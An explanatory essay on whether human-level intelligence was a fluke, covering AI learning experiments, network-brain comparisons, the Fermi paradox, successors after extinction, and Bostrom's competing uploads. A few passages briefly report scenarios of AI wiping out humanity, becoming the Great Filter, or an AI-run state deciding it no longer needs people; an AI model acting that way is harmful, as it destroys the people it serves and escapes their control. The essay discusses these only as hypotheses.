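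Other systems learn from what a camera or a screen shows. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program Dreamer had learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Finding diamonds requires a long series of steps, such as cutting wood, making tools and digging. Dreamer learned to predict the results of its actions and practiced inside those predictions. The researchers rewarded intermediate steps, as the Avida experiment with digital organisms did.

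Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one young child wore at times over two years. The networks learned without labels to tell many kinds of objects apart, and reached about 70 percent of the performance of a network trained on a standard collection of over a million photographs. This makes it less likely that recognizing objects requires much inborn knowledge. The result has little bearing on reasoning, and the child had already shaped what the networks saw by choosing where to look.

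Nobody has yet built a system that developed general reasoning and language without learning from people. Such a system would be much stronger evidence that human-level intelligence is easy to reach once networks can learn. It would not show how easily life, complex cells or neurons evolve, because engineers skip those steps. AI could therefore show that the last part of the path to human intelligence was easy even if the earlier parts were almost impossible.

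### Whether networks and brains end up alike

Researchers can also test for convergence by comparing how networks and brains represent the same things, meaning the pattern of activity that an image or a word produces in each. If very different systems arrive at similar patterns, some ways of representing the world may be more likely to arise than others, which would make at least part of cognition less contingent.

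In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained networks to recognize objects, then used them to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to pictures. The networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained them to imitate a brain. Similarly, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that, among 43 language models, those that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the brain activity of people who were reading or listening.

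Artificial networks also resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models that had learned only from images with models that had learned only from text. For each of about a thousand captioned pictures, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then checked how many of those pictures' captions were also among the ten closest to the original caption in a language model. The overlap increased as the language models got better. The researchers suggest that all these systems are converging on a shared model of reality. But the greatest overlap was only about 16 percent, far above the 1 percent or so expected by chance but far below complete agreement, and they leave open how to interpret it.

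The source of this similarity matters for contingency. In 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained vision models of different sizes on different kinds of images and compared them with recordings of human brain activity. Larger models with more training matched the brain better, and so did models trained on everyday photographs rather than satellite or microscope images. If the researchers are right, a network comes to resemble a human brain partly because it is trained on the kinds of things humans see. An octopus, or an intelligent species on another planet, might represent the world quite differently.

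Critics doubt that these comparisons measure what they seem to. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a network can predict brain activity well even if it uses different features from the brain, because the two sets of features can occur together in photographs. They prefer experiments that separate those features. In one such experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People usually call such a picture a cat, while the standard networks of the time tended to classify it as an elephant.

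Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found a more basic problem in some of the comparisons with language models. Brain activity changes slowly, so two moments close together in a recording look alike whatever the person is reading. If researchers fit the comparison on one of those moments and test it on the other, almost anything that tracks time will seem to predict brain activity. When Feghhi and colleagues split the data this way, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

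Some of the similarity between artificial networks and brains may come from researchers' design choices. Many mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. In 2018, two teams reported that networks trained to track position developed similar units, apparently without being designed to. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) then trained more than 11,000 such networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed anything like grid cells. The pattern appeared mainly when the researchers made particular choices about how the network's output should represent position, and those choices would be hard to justify without already knowing what is in the brain.

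## Whether intelligence would return after extinction or last beyond biology

If humans died out, another species might eventually build a civilization. How likely that is depends on how hard it is for human-level intelligence to evolve. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that chimpanzees, as our close relatives, might evolve in a similar direction within several million years if they survived us. If every primate died, other mammals would still have hundreds of millions of years to do the same. But he adds that some step on the way to humans may have been extremely unlikely, and that the absence of any sign of aliens suggests one was. He concludes that we can't count on another species to replace us.

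Earth has enough time left for human-level intelligence to evolve again, if it happens as fast as it did in our lineage. The planet has about a billion years left, roughly 140 times the seven million years since our split from chimpanzees. But that figure comes from the one lineage where the change happened, so it shows how fast the change can be and not how long it usually takes. Chimpanzees have had the same seven million years and have got as far as stone hammers.

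### Candidates for a second try

Evolution sometimes replaces what has died out. On Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, the white-throated rail lost the ability to fly and then died out when the sea covered the atoll about 136,000 years ago. New rails later flew in from Madagascar, and their descendants lost flight too. Big Think also cites sea turtles, which have evolved jaws for grazing on seagrass several times. But the flightless rail evolved again from flying rails that had survived on Madagascar. Humans have no such parent species, because every other hominin is extinct.

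In *The World without Us* (2007), the journalist Alan Weisman suggests baboons as our successors. Like our ancestors, they adapted to savannas as Africa's forests shrank, but they have lived there for a couple of million years without moving noticeably toward technology. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* wrongly says they have the largest brains of any primate except humans. A chimpanzee's brain is more than twice as heavy.

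In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus thinks that evolution on other planets may well produce animals that learn, use tools and predict what their companions will do, but she doubts that it would produce minds like ours. If she is right, evolution on Earth after human extinction could also produce many clever animals but no minds like ours, as it did for most of the past 100 million years.

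### What else dies

The chance that intelligence would return also depends on what else survives our extinction. People can store food, live underground and make medicines, so an asteroid impact bad enough to kill everyone would probably kill nearly every other large land animal too. An engineered disease might kill humans but leave chimpanzees unharmed. An AI system that wiped out humanity might still exist afterwards and could prevent any other species from developing technology.

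The table below shows how much this matters, assuming that human-level intelligence has the same small chance of evolving in every million years once there are clever land animals such as apes, elephants and crows. The middle column gives the chance that it evolves in the next billion years if such animals survive. The last column assumes that only simple animals survive and that clever ones take 600 million years to evolve again, which leaves 400 million years for human-level intelligence to evolve.

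| Average wait once there are clever land animals | Chance of return if they survive | Chance of return if only simple animals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 33% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 4% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1% | 0.04% |

In this example, losing the clever animals never cuts the chance that intelligence returns by much more than half, while the difficulty of the last step changes it a thousandfold. A catastrophe that left only bacteria would be far worse, because cells with nuclei took about 2 billion years to appear after life began, and Earth probably won't stay habitable that long.

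*Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) reports Mayr's argument that intelligence on Earth belongs only to the chordates, so it would never have evolved without them. On that view, intelligence would not return if a disaster killed every vertebrate. Octopuses are a reason to doubt this, since they are intelligent invertebrates, though they would still have to develop technology without fire and culture while living mostly alone.

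### What a second chance is worth

Suppose the long-term future of our civilization is worth 1. If intelligence returns after human extinction with probability *p*, and its civilization is worth a fraction *v* of ours, then the expected loss is 1 − *pv* instead of 1. With *p* at 0.6 and *v* at 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.7. This figure covers only the distant future, and the deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad whatever evolved later.

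The formula matters most when we compare disasters. Suppose that successors would be worth as much as we are. If a disease killed only humans and left a 90 percent chance that intelligence would return, the loss would be 0.1. If an impact left a 10 percent chance, the loss would be 0.9, nine times as much. But if the chances were 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the losses would be nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.999. Anyone who thinks that intelligence was a fluke can therefore ignore whether chimpanzees would survive when estimating the loss to the long-term future.

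*v* depends on several factors. One is delay, which matters little. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity, calculates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe we could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, waiting 100 million years for a successor would put about 2 percent of it out of reach. Another factor is whether the successors would survive their own inventions. If their chance of surviving is the same as ours, the risk doesn't change *v*, because it reduces the expected value of both civilizations equally.

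*v* could also be greater than 1 if the successors were kinder or wiser than people. Extinction would be better for the long-term future if *pv* were above 1. With *p* at 0.6, that would require successors more than two-thirds better than us. If they filled the galaxy with suffering, *v* would be negative and the loss would be greater than 1. Nobody knows how to estimate *v*, and it depends partly on whether our values deserve any special weight.

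### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations. Mills and colleagues explain that even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so any species that wanted to settle it has had plenty of time. In the 1990s Robin Hanson used this puzzle to argue about our own future. He listed nine steps from a suitable planet to a civilization that spreads across the galaxy, eight of which lie in Earth's past. Since nobody seems to have completed all nine, he reasoned that at least one must be very unlikely. He called whatever makes the whole path unlikely the Great Filter.

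Suppose the galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets and no civilization has spread from any of them. The chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization that spreads is then probably no more than about one in 100 billion. If evolution produces a species like ours on only one in 100 billion such planets, that is enough to explain why no civilization has spread. If it does so on one in a thousand, the galaxy has had about 100 million civilizations at our stage, and something has stopped practically all of them from spreading. An unlikely origin is therefore good news about our future, because it removes one reason to expect that civilizations like ours are doomed, though it doesn't reduce the danger of nuclear war.

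For the same reason, Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets around one star, that would mean life starts easily, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead of us.

An unlikely origin also means that more depends on us. *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018) concludes from Carter's argument that humanity would bear a heavy responsibility as perhaps the only intelligent civilization in the galaxy. A rare origin would make us more likely to last and less likely to have successors, and both would make our extinction a greater loss. Suppose that if intelligence evolves easily, we have a 1 percent chance of lasting and a 90 percent chance of equally good successors. The expected loss from our extinction would then be 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, where 1 is the value of a civilization that lasts. If intelligence is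 a fluke, we might have a 50 percent chance of lasting and a 1 percent chance of successors, and the expected loss would be about 0.5. I have invented these numbers, but any similar ones would make the loss far greater if intelligence is rare.

The two rules for reasoning about observers give different answers here as well. Katja Grace pointed out in 2010 that SIA favors a filter ahead of us, because far more civilizations reach our stage if the filter comes later. SSA, with civilizations at our stage as the reference class, gives no such reason to expect the filter ahead.

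In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI could be the filter, because it may arrive before a civilization has settled more than one planet. That would explain why the civilizations that build AI disappear, but it explains the silence less well, since an AI system that outlived its makers could spread across the galaxy in their place. The explanation would work only if the machines usually perished too, for instance in a war they helped to fight.

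### Whether there is anything to explain

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise anyone. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins. They normally put in one best guess for each fraction, which hides how uncertain they are.

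Sandberg and his colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown fractions, which multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization. Each fraction is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is around 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each fraction at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the galaxy has no civilizations about 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100, because a few combinations produce thousands of civilizations and offset the many that produce almost none.

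"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on the scientific literature and finds a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 39 to 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If those estimates are right, the lack of any sign of other civilizations is only weak evidence of danger ahead for us, because we should have expected it anyway.

Their argument against single best guesses is convincing, but the percentages depend heavily on the range they chose for the origin of life, which spans a great many orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks life starts easily on wet, rocky planets would use the same method and conclude that the galaxy is much less empty. Sandberg and Drexler also worked on the analysis of evolutionary transitions by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose results depend on a similar choice.

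Lukas Finnveden (2019) applied SIA to their estimates and found that if humanity didn't settle the space it could reach, other civilizations would probably settle much of it. In that case, aliens as well as apes could limit the loss from our extinction, and *p* should include both.

Other researchers deny that anyone has shown there are no signals to find. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for signals aren't puzzled that they have found none, because they have searched so little. In 2018 Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar compared the radio searches up to then to checking a hot tub's worth of water from all of Earth's oceans. The limited searching is a good reason not to expect a signal by now, but it is a weaker answer to Fermi, who asked why nobody had come here. Mills and colleagues expect technology to be common on old planets like Earth, so they in particular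 need another reason why it hasn't spread.

### Minds that keep improving

A civilization that avoids extinction might still lose its intelligence, or its intelligence might take a form we would not recognize. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in 2003 that knowledge and intelligence drive cultural evolution, so a culture that can improve its intelligence will do so. Culture changes much faster than genes, and eventually the easiest improvements would require replacing the evolved brain. Dick concluded that most old civilizations are probably postbiological.

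His conclusion depends on civilizations lasting a long time. If they usually become postbiological within 10,000 years of inventing radio and last 10 million years, only about one in a thousand would still be biological at any given moment. Lineweaver estimates that the average Earth-like planet in the galaxy is about 6.4 billion years old, almost 2 billion years older than Earth, which suggests that many civilizations could be old. An essay in Scientific American reaches a similar conclusion from the biological limits on brains.

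Dick's principle isn't a law, because people often choose comfort, tradition or children over greater intelligence, and a culture could forbid changes to its members' minds. But the principle could still hold if only a few cultures improved their intelligence and became more powerful, since they might displace the others or force them to follow. This argument assumes that competition favors intelligence, which it doesn't always do.

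### Minds that stop thinking

In Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), civilizations lose their intelligence. Its astrobiologists find that species can travel between stars for millions of years, but that none has stayed self-aware for its whole history. In *"Permanence" - An Adaptationist Solution to Fermi's Paradox?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković examines this idea as a serious explanation for why we have found no signs of other civilizations. He connects it to adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits of living things. On this view, intelligence is an adaptation that a species keeps only while it brings an advantage, and that advantage can disappear because every environment eventually changes.

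One of Schroeder's characters argues that people could move into a crocodile swamp by draining it or building equipment for living underwater, but that over thousands of years a war or political collapse would interrupt the maintenance. The crocodiles would then take over again, because they only need to swim and eat. He adds that we stop thinking about anything we have mastered, such as walking, and that a species that mastered physics in the same way could run its machines by instinct. In the novel, one ancient civilization tries to prevent this, but fitter descendants that need no tools or records replace it on all its worlds.

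Animals sometimes lose brains they no longer need. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* describes *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives inside crabs. Its ancestors lived freely and kept their brains as adults. The young barnacle finds a crab, injects a mass of its own cells, and leaves its brain behind. It then grows through the crab like a root system. A machine civilization that looked after its makers well enough could likewise leave them with no need to think.

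Schroeder's account of skill is less convincing. Walking becomes automatic with practice in a single lifetime, but learned habits don't pass into the genes. A skill becomes an instinct only if it stays useful in much the same form for many generations while selection favors those who find it easiest. Technology has never stayed the same for that long. A species could also have excellent instincts for physics and still think about other things.

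Ćirković raises two objections of his own. Luck often decides who survives a mass extinction, so adaptation can't explain the whole history of life, on Earth or elsewhere. And an advanced civilization could build many layers of protection against its own decline, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. If each of five layers had a 1 percent chance of failing in any century, and they failed independently, all five would fail in the same century about once every trillion years. But the layers might not be independent, because they would all weaken together if the people who maintain them gradually lost interest in thinking.

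He also describes a suggestion by the writer Vladimir Khlumov and the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov that intelligence needs something left to find out. If the universe contains a finite amount of information, a civilization might eventually understand all of it and no longer need intelligence. But that would take a very long time, and mathematics alone offers unlimited problems.

Dick and Schroeder disagree about whether a civilization can choose which traits it passes on. If it can, it can keep intelligence even when intelligence no longer helps its members survive and reproduce. Otherwise, whatever reproduces best will take over. Postbiological minds could resist gradual change in a way brains can't, because software can check its copies for errors and repair them.

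### Intelligence that defeats itself

In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* (2021), the biologist Stefan Arold thinks that intelligence can stop benefiting a species long before that species builds anything. He argues that other animals could have met the usual requirements for human-like intelligence, including tool use, complex societies and enough food for a larger brain. Since only humans reached our level, he suspects that such intelligence usually harms animals that approach it.

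His main example is the capuchin. These monkeys are clever enough to reach food that most other animals can't get, but they spend much of their time on harassment and dangerous games, including poking one another in the eye. Fights with other capuchins are their main cause of death. If greater intelligence requires the emotional and social complexity that leads to this behavior, the harms could grow along with the benefits.

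Arold also points to mental illness, which affects about one person in four, and to genes that both help build complex brains and raise the risk of disease. More repeats in the gene for huntingtin, for instance, seem to help the early nervous system form, but too many cause Huntington's disease. A third disadvantage is that a skill can deplete the resource it depends on. Long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand use stones to open shellfish, and they do it so well that the shellfish are becoming smaller and scarcer. If this continues, the skill could become useless and disappear.

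The macaques are a good example of a technology that undermines itself, but the rest of the case is weaker. Mental illness has not stopped humans from becoming one of the most numerous large animals on Earth, and natural selection depends on how many descendants survive, not on how peaceful their lives are. Capuchins are doing well too. Arold admits that nobody can calculate how likely all the necessary traits are to come together in one species. If that combination is rare, its rarity would be enough to explain why only one species has such intelligence, even if intelligence isn't harmful.

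Arold suggests that humans escaped the trap because their brains grew quickly and their populations were sparse. At about 10 people per 100 square kilometres, they rarely competed with one another. The low density is plausible, but the speed is doubtful, since hominin brains took about three million years to triple in size. If he is right, many species could start evolving toward human-level intelligence after our extinction, but nearly all would reverse direction before reaching it. He also fears that people now live so densely, and use resources so fast, that the disadvantages humans once escaped are now affecting us.

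### Competition among postbiological minds

Intelligence might also survive while everything people value about it disappears. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, questions whether evolution will keep leading somewhere good just because it led from simple cells to conscious, reasoning people. The observation selection effect makes this history poor evidence that such progress was likely, and even if it was inevitable so far, it might not continue.

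He imagines a future in which people can upload their minds by scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Uploads can copy themselves and trade mental abilities, so someone who needs to do accounts or make a difficult decision can rent a module for it. Doing everything oneself becomes pleasant but inefficient, like growing one's own vegetables today. Over time, those who outsource the most outcompete the others. Human minds may combine so many abilities only because neurons make them hard to separate. The result could be a rich and highly complex society in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from it.

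In Bostrom's other scenario the minds stay conscious, but competition leaves them no time for anything except work. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and sport because these tastes once helped their ancestors, or at least did them little harm, but the same tastes may not help minds compete in the future.

Today many people have fewer children than they could afford, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves in days. Even if they expanded into space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while their numbers could grow exponentially. If their numbers did grow that fast, average income would fall until they could not afford to make more copies, and small differences in efficiency would decide who survived.

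A small advantage in growth is enough for a rare kind of upload to become common. Suppose one upload in a million cares only about making copies of itself, and its kind grows 1 percent faster than the rest in every round of copying. It would make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds. That would take less than four years if each round took a day, compared with about 35,000 years for humans with 25-year generations.

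Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. He doubts it, because uploads wouldn't need to attract mates and could prove their qualities using fewer resources, much as lenders already look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. He adds that minds with other interests could lose even if they never died out, because the copiers would take a growing share of the universe's resources.

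Bostrom's argument assumes that consciousness and enjoyment are a competitive disadvantage. If flexible planning requires consciousness, competition can't remove one without removing the other, but nobody knows whether it does. The argument also assumes that competition continues. *The Selfish Machine* reports that Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, like Pinker, see no reason for AI systems to want power, since natural selection doesn't produce them. It compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, where people can select for obedience. But it accepts that AI systems could become dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control, which is much closer to the future Bostrom describes.

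The Scientific American opinion essay *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes a similar argument about two countries run by AI, in which people no longer do useful work. One spends its resources on keeping its people happy, and the other spends more on growth and technology. The second becomes more powerful, may conquer the first, and could eventually decide that it doesn't need people. The essay also offers hope, because new forms of life don't always eliminate old ones. Bacteria still thrive billions of years after the first complex cells appeared, and some now live in the guts of animals. People might survive in the same way, though bacteria did so partly because larger organisms depend on them.

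### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom would rather change which minds succeed than try to prevent the copiers from appearing. Prevention would be hard because software could avoid random mutations, but new combinations of modules would still have unpredictable effects, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that remain conscious and do things for their own sake, so that they can compete.

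A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than rivals that didn't, and would eventually lose to them. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that nearly everyone enforces. It wouldn't have to control much of daily life, and it could allow many kinds of minds, including those with no interest in fun.

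His argument is conditional. He doesn't claim that competition will go badly if nobody intervenes, and he warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. That danger is serious, because having no outside rivals would protect a tyrannical singleton as well as a good one. A partial solution might be better, such as agreements that limit only how quickly minds may copy themselves. These would slow the most dangerous kind of growth without requiring anyone to decide which ways of living are worthwhile, though they would still need enforcement everywhere.

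### Whether accidental values bind us

Bostrom wants to protect what people value now, but those values are products of history too. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people had grown up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Some readers conclude that our values are an accident with no special claim on us, and that we have no good reason to object if other minds replace them. Schroeder's characters come close to this view when they treat the importance of intelligence as a human prejudice.

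One possible conclusion is that fitter minds deserve to inherit the world. Bostrom objects that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good outcome. Being fitter means leaving more descendants, whether or not it is good that they exist.

A more careful version of the argument concerns knowledge. The philosopher Richard Joyce asks you to imagine learning that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. You should stop trusting the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. If evolution gave us moral beliefs only because they helped our ancestors to cooperate and raise children, perhaps we should stop trusting those as well. Evolution also gave us the ability to count, but counting is different because it helps to get the answer right. Someone who sees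 three lions enter a cave and two come out is safer knowing that one is still inside.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) directed this argument at moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If evolution shaped our values without regard to facts about what is good or bad, our values would match those facts only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative, that our ancestors survived because they could detect the facts, is a scientific claim, and a worse one than the simpler explanation that parents who cared about their children left more descendants.

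Realists have several answers. David Enoch argued in 2010 that survival is usually good, so a process that makes us value what helps us survive will point us roughly in the right direction. Street would object that he relies on one of the evolved values in question. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) accept that evolution undermines the case for favoring ourselves and our relatives, but think reason supports equal concern for everyone, which natural selection is unlikely to have favored. Critics reply that equal concern may simply extend feelings that evolved for small groups.

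Street thinks things can still matter. In her view, our reasons come from what we value, so our values don't need to match anything outside us. If you love your daughter because of hormones that evolved in early mammals, learning this gives you no reason to love her less. A contingent origin is a problem for beliefs that are supposed to be about independent facts, but it isn't necessarily a problem for love, curiosity or the wish that someone will still be listening to music in a million years.

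The argument also can't justify preferring our replacements. If human values have no authority because their history was accidental, neither do any other values with such a history, including the belief that the most intelligent or successful minds ought to take over. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears, from final extinction, in which it leaves no successor. People who welcome a posthuman species as an improvement are still judging it by human standards.

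These views lead to different estimates of *v*, the worth of a civilization that might follow ours. A realist who expects careful thinkers to discover the same moral facts has some reason to put it close to 1. Someone who agrees with Street has to ask how much the successors would care about what we care about. Apes and elephants, which look after their young for years, might share a good deal with us, and octopuses, whose young never meet their mothers, much less.
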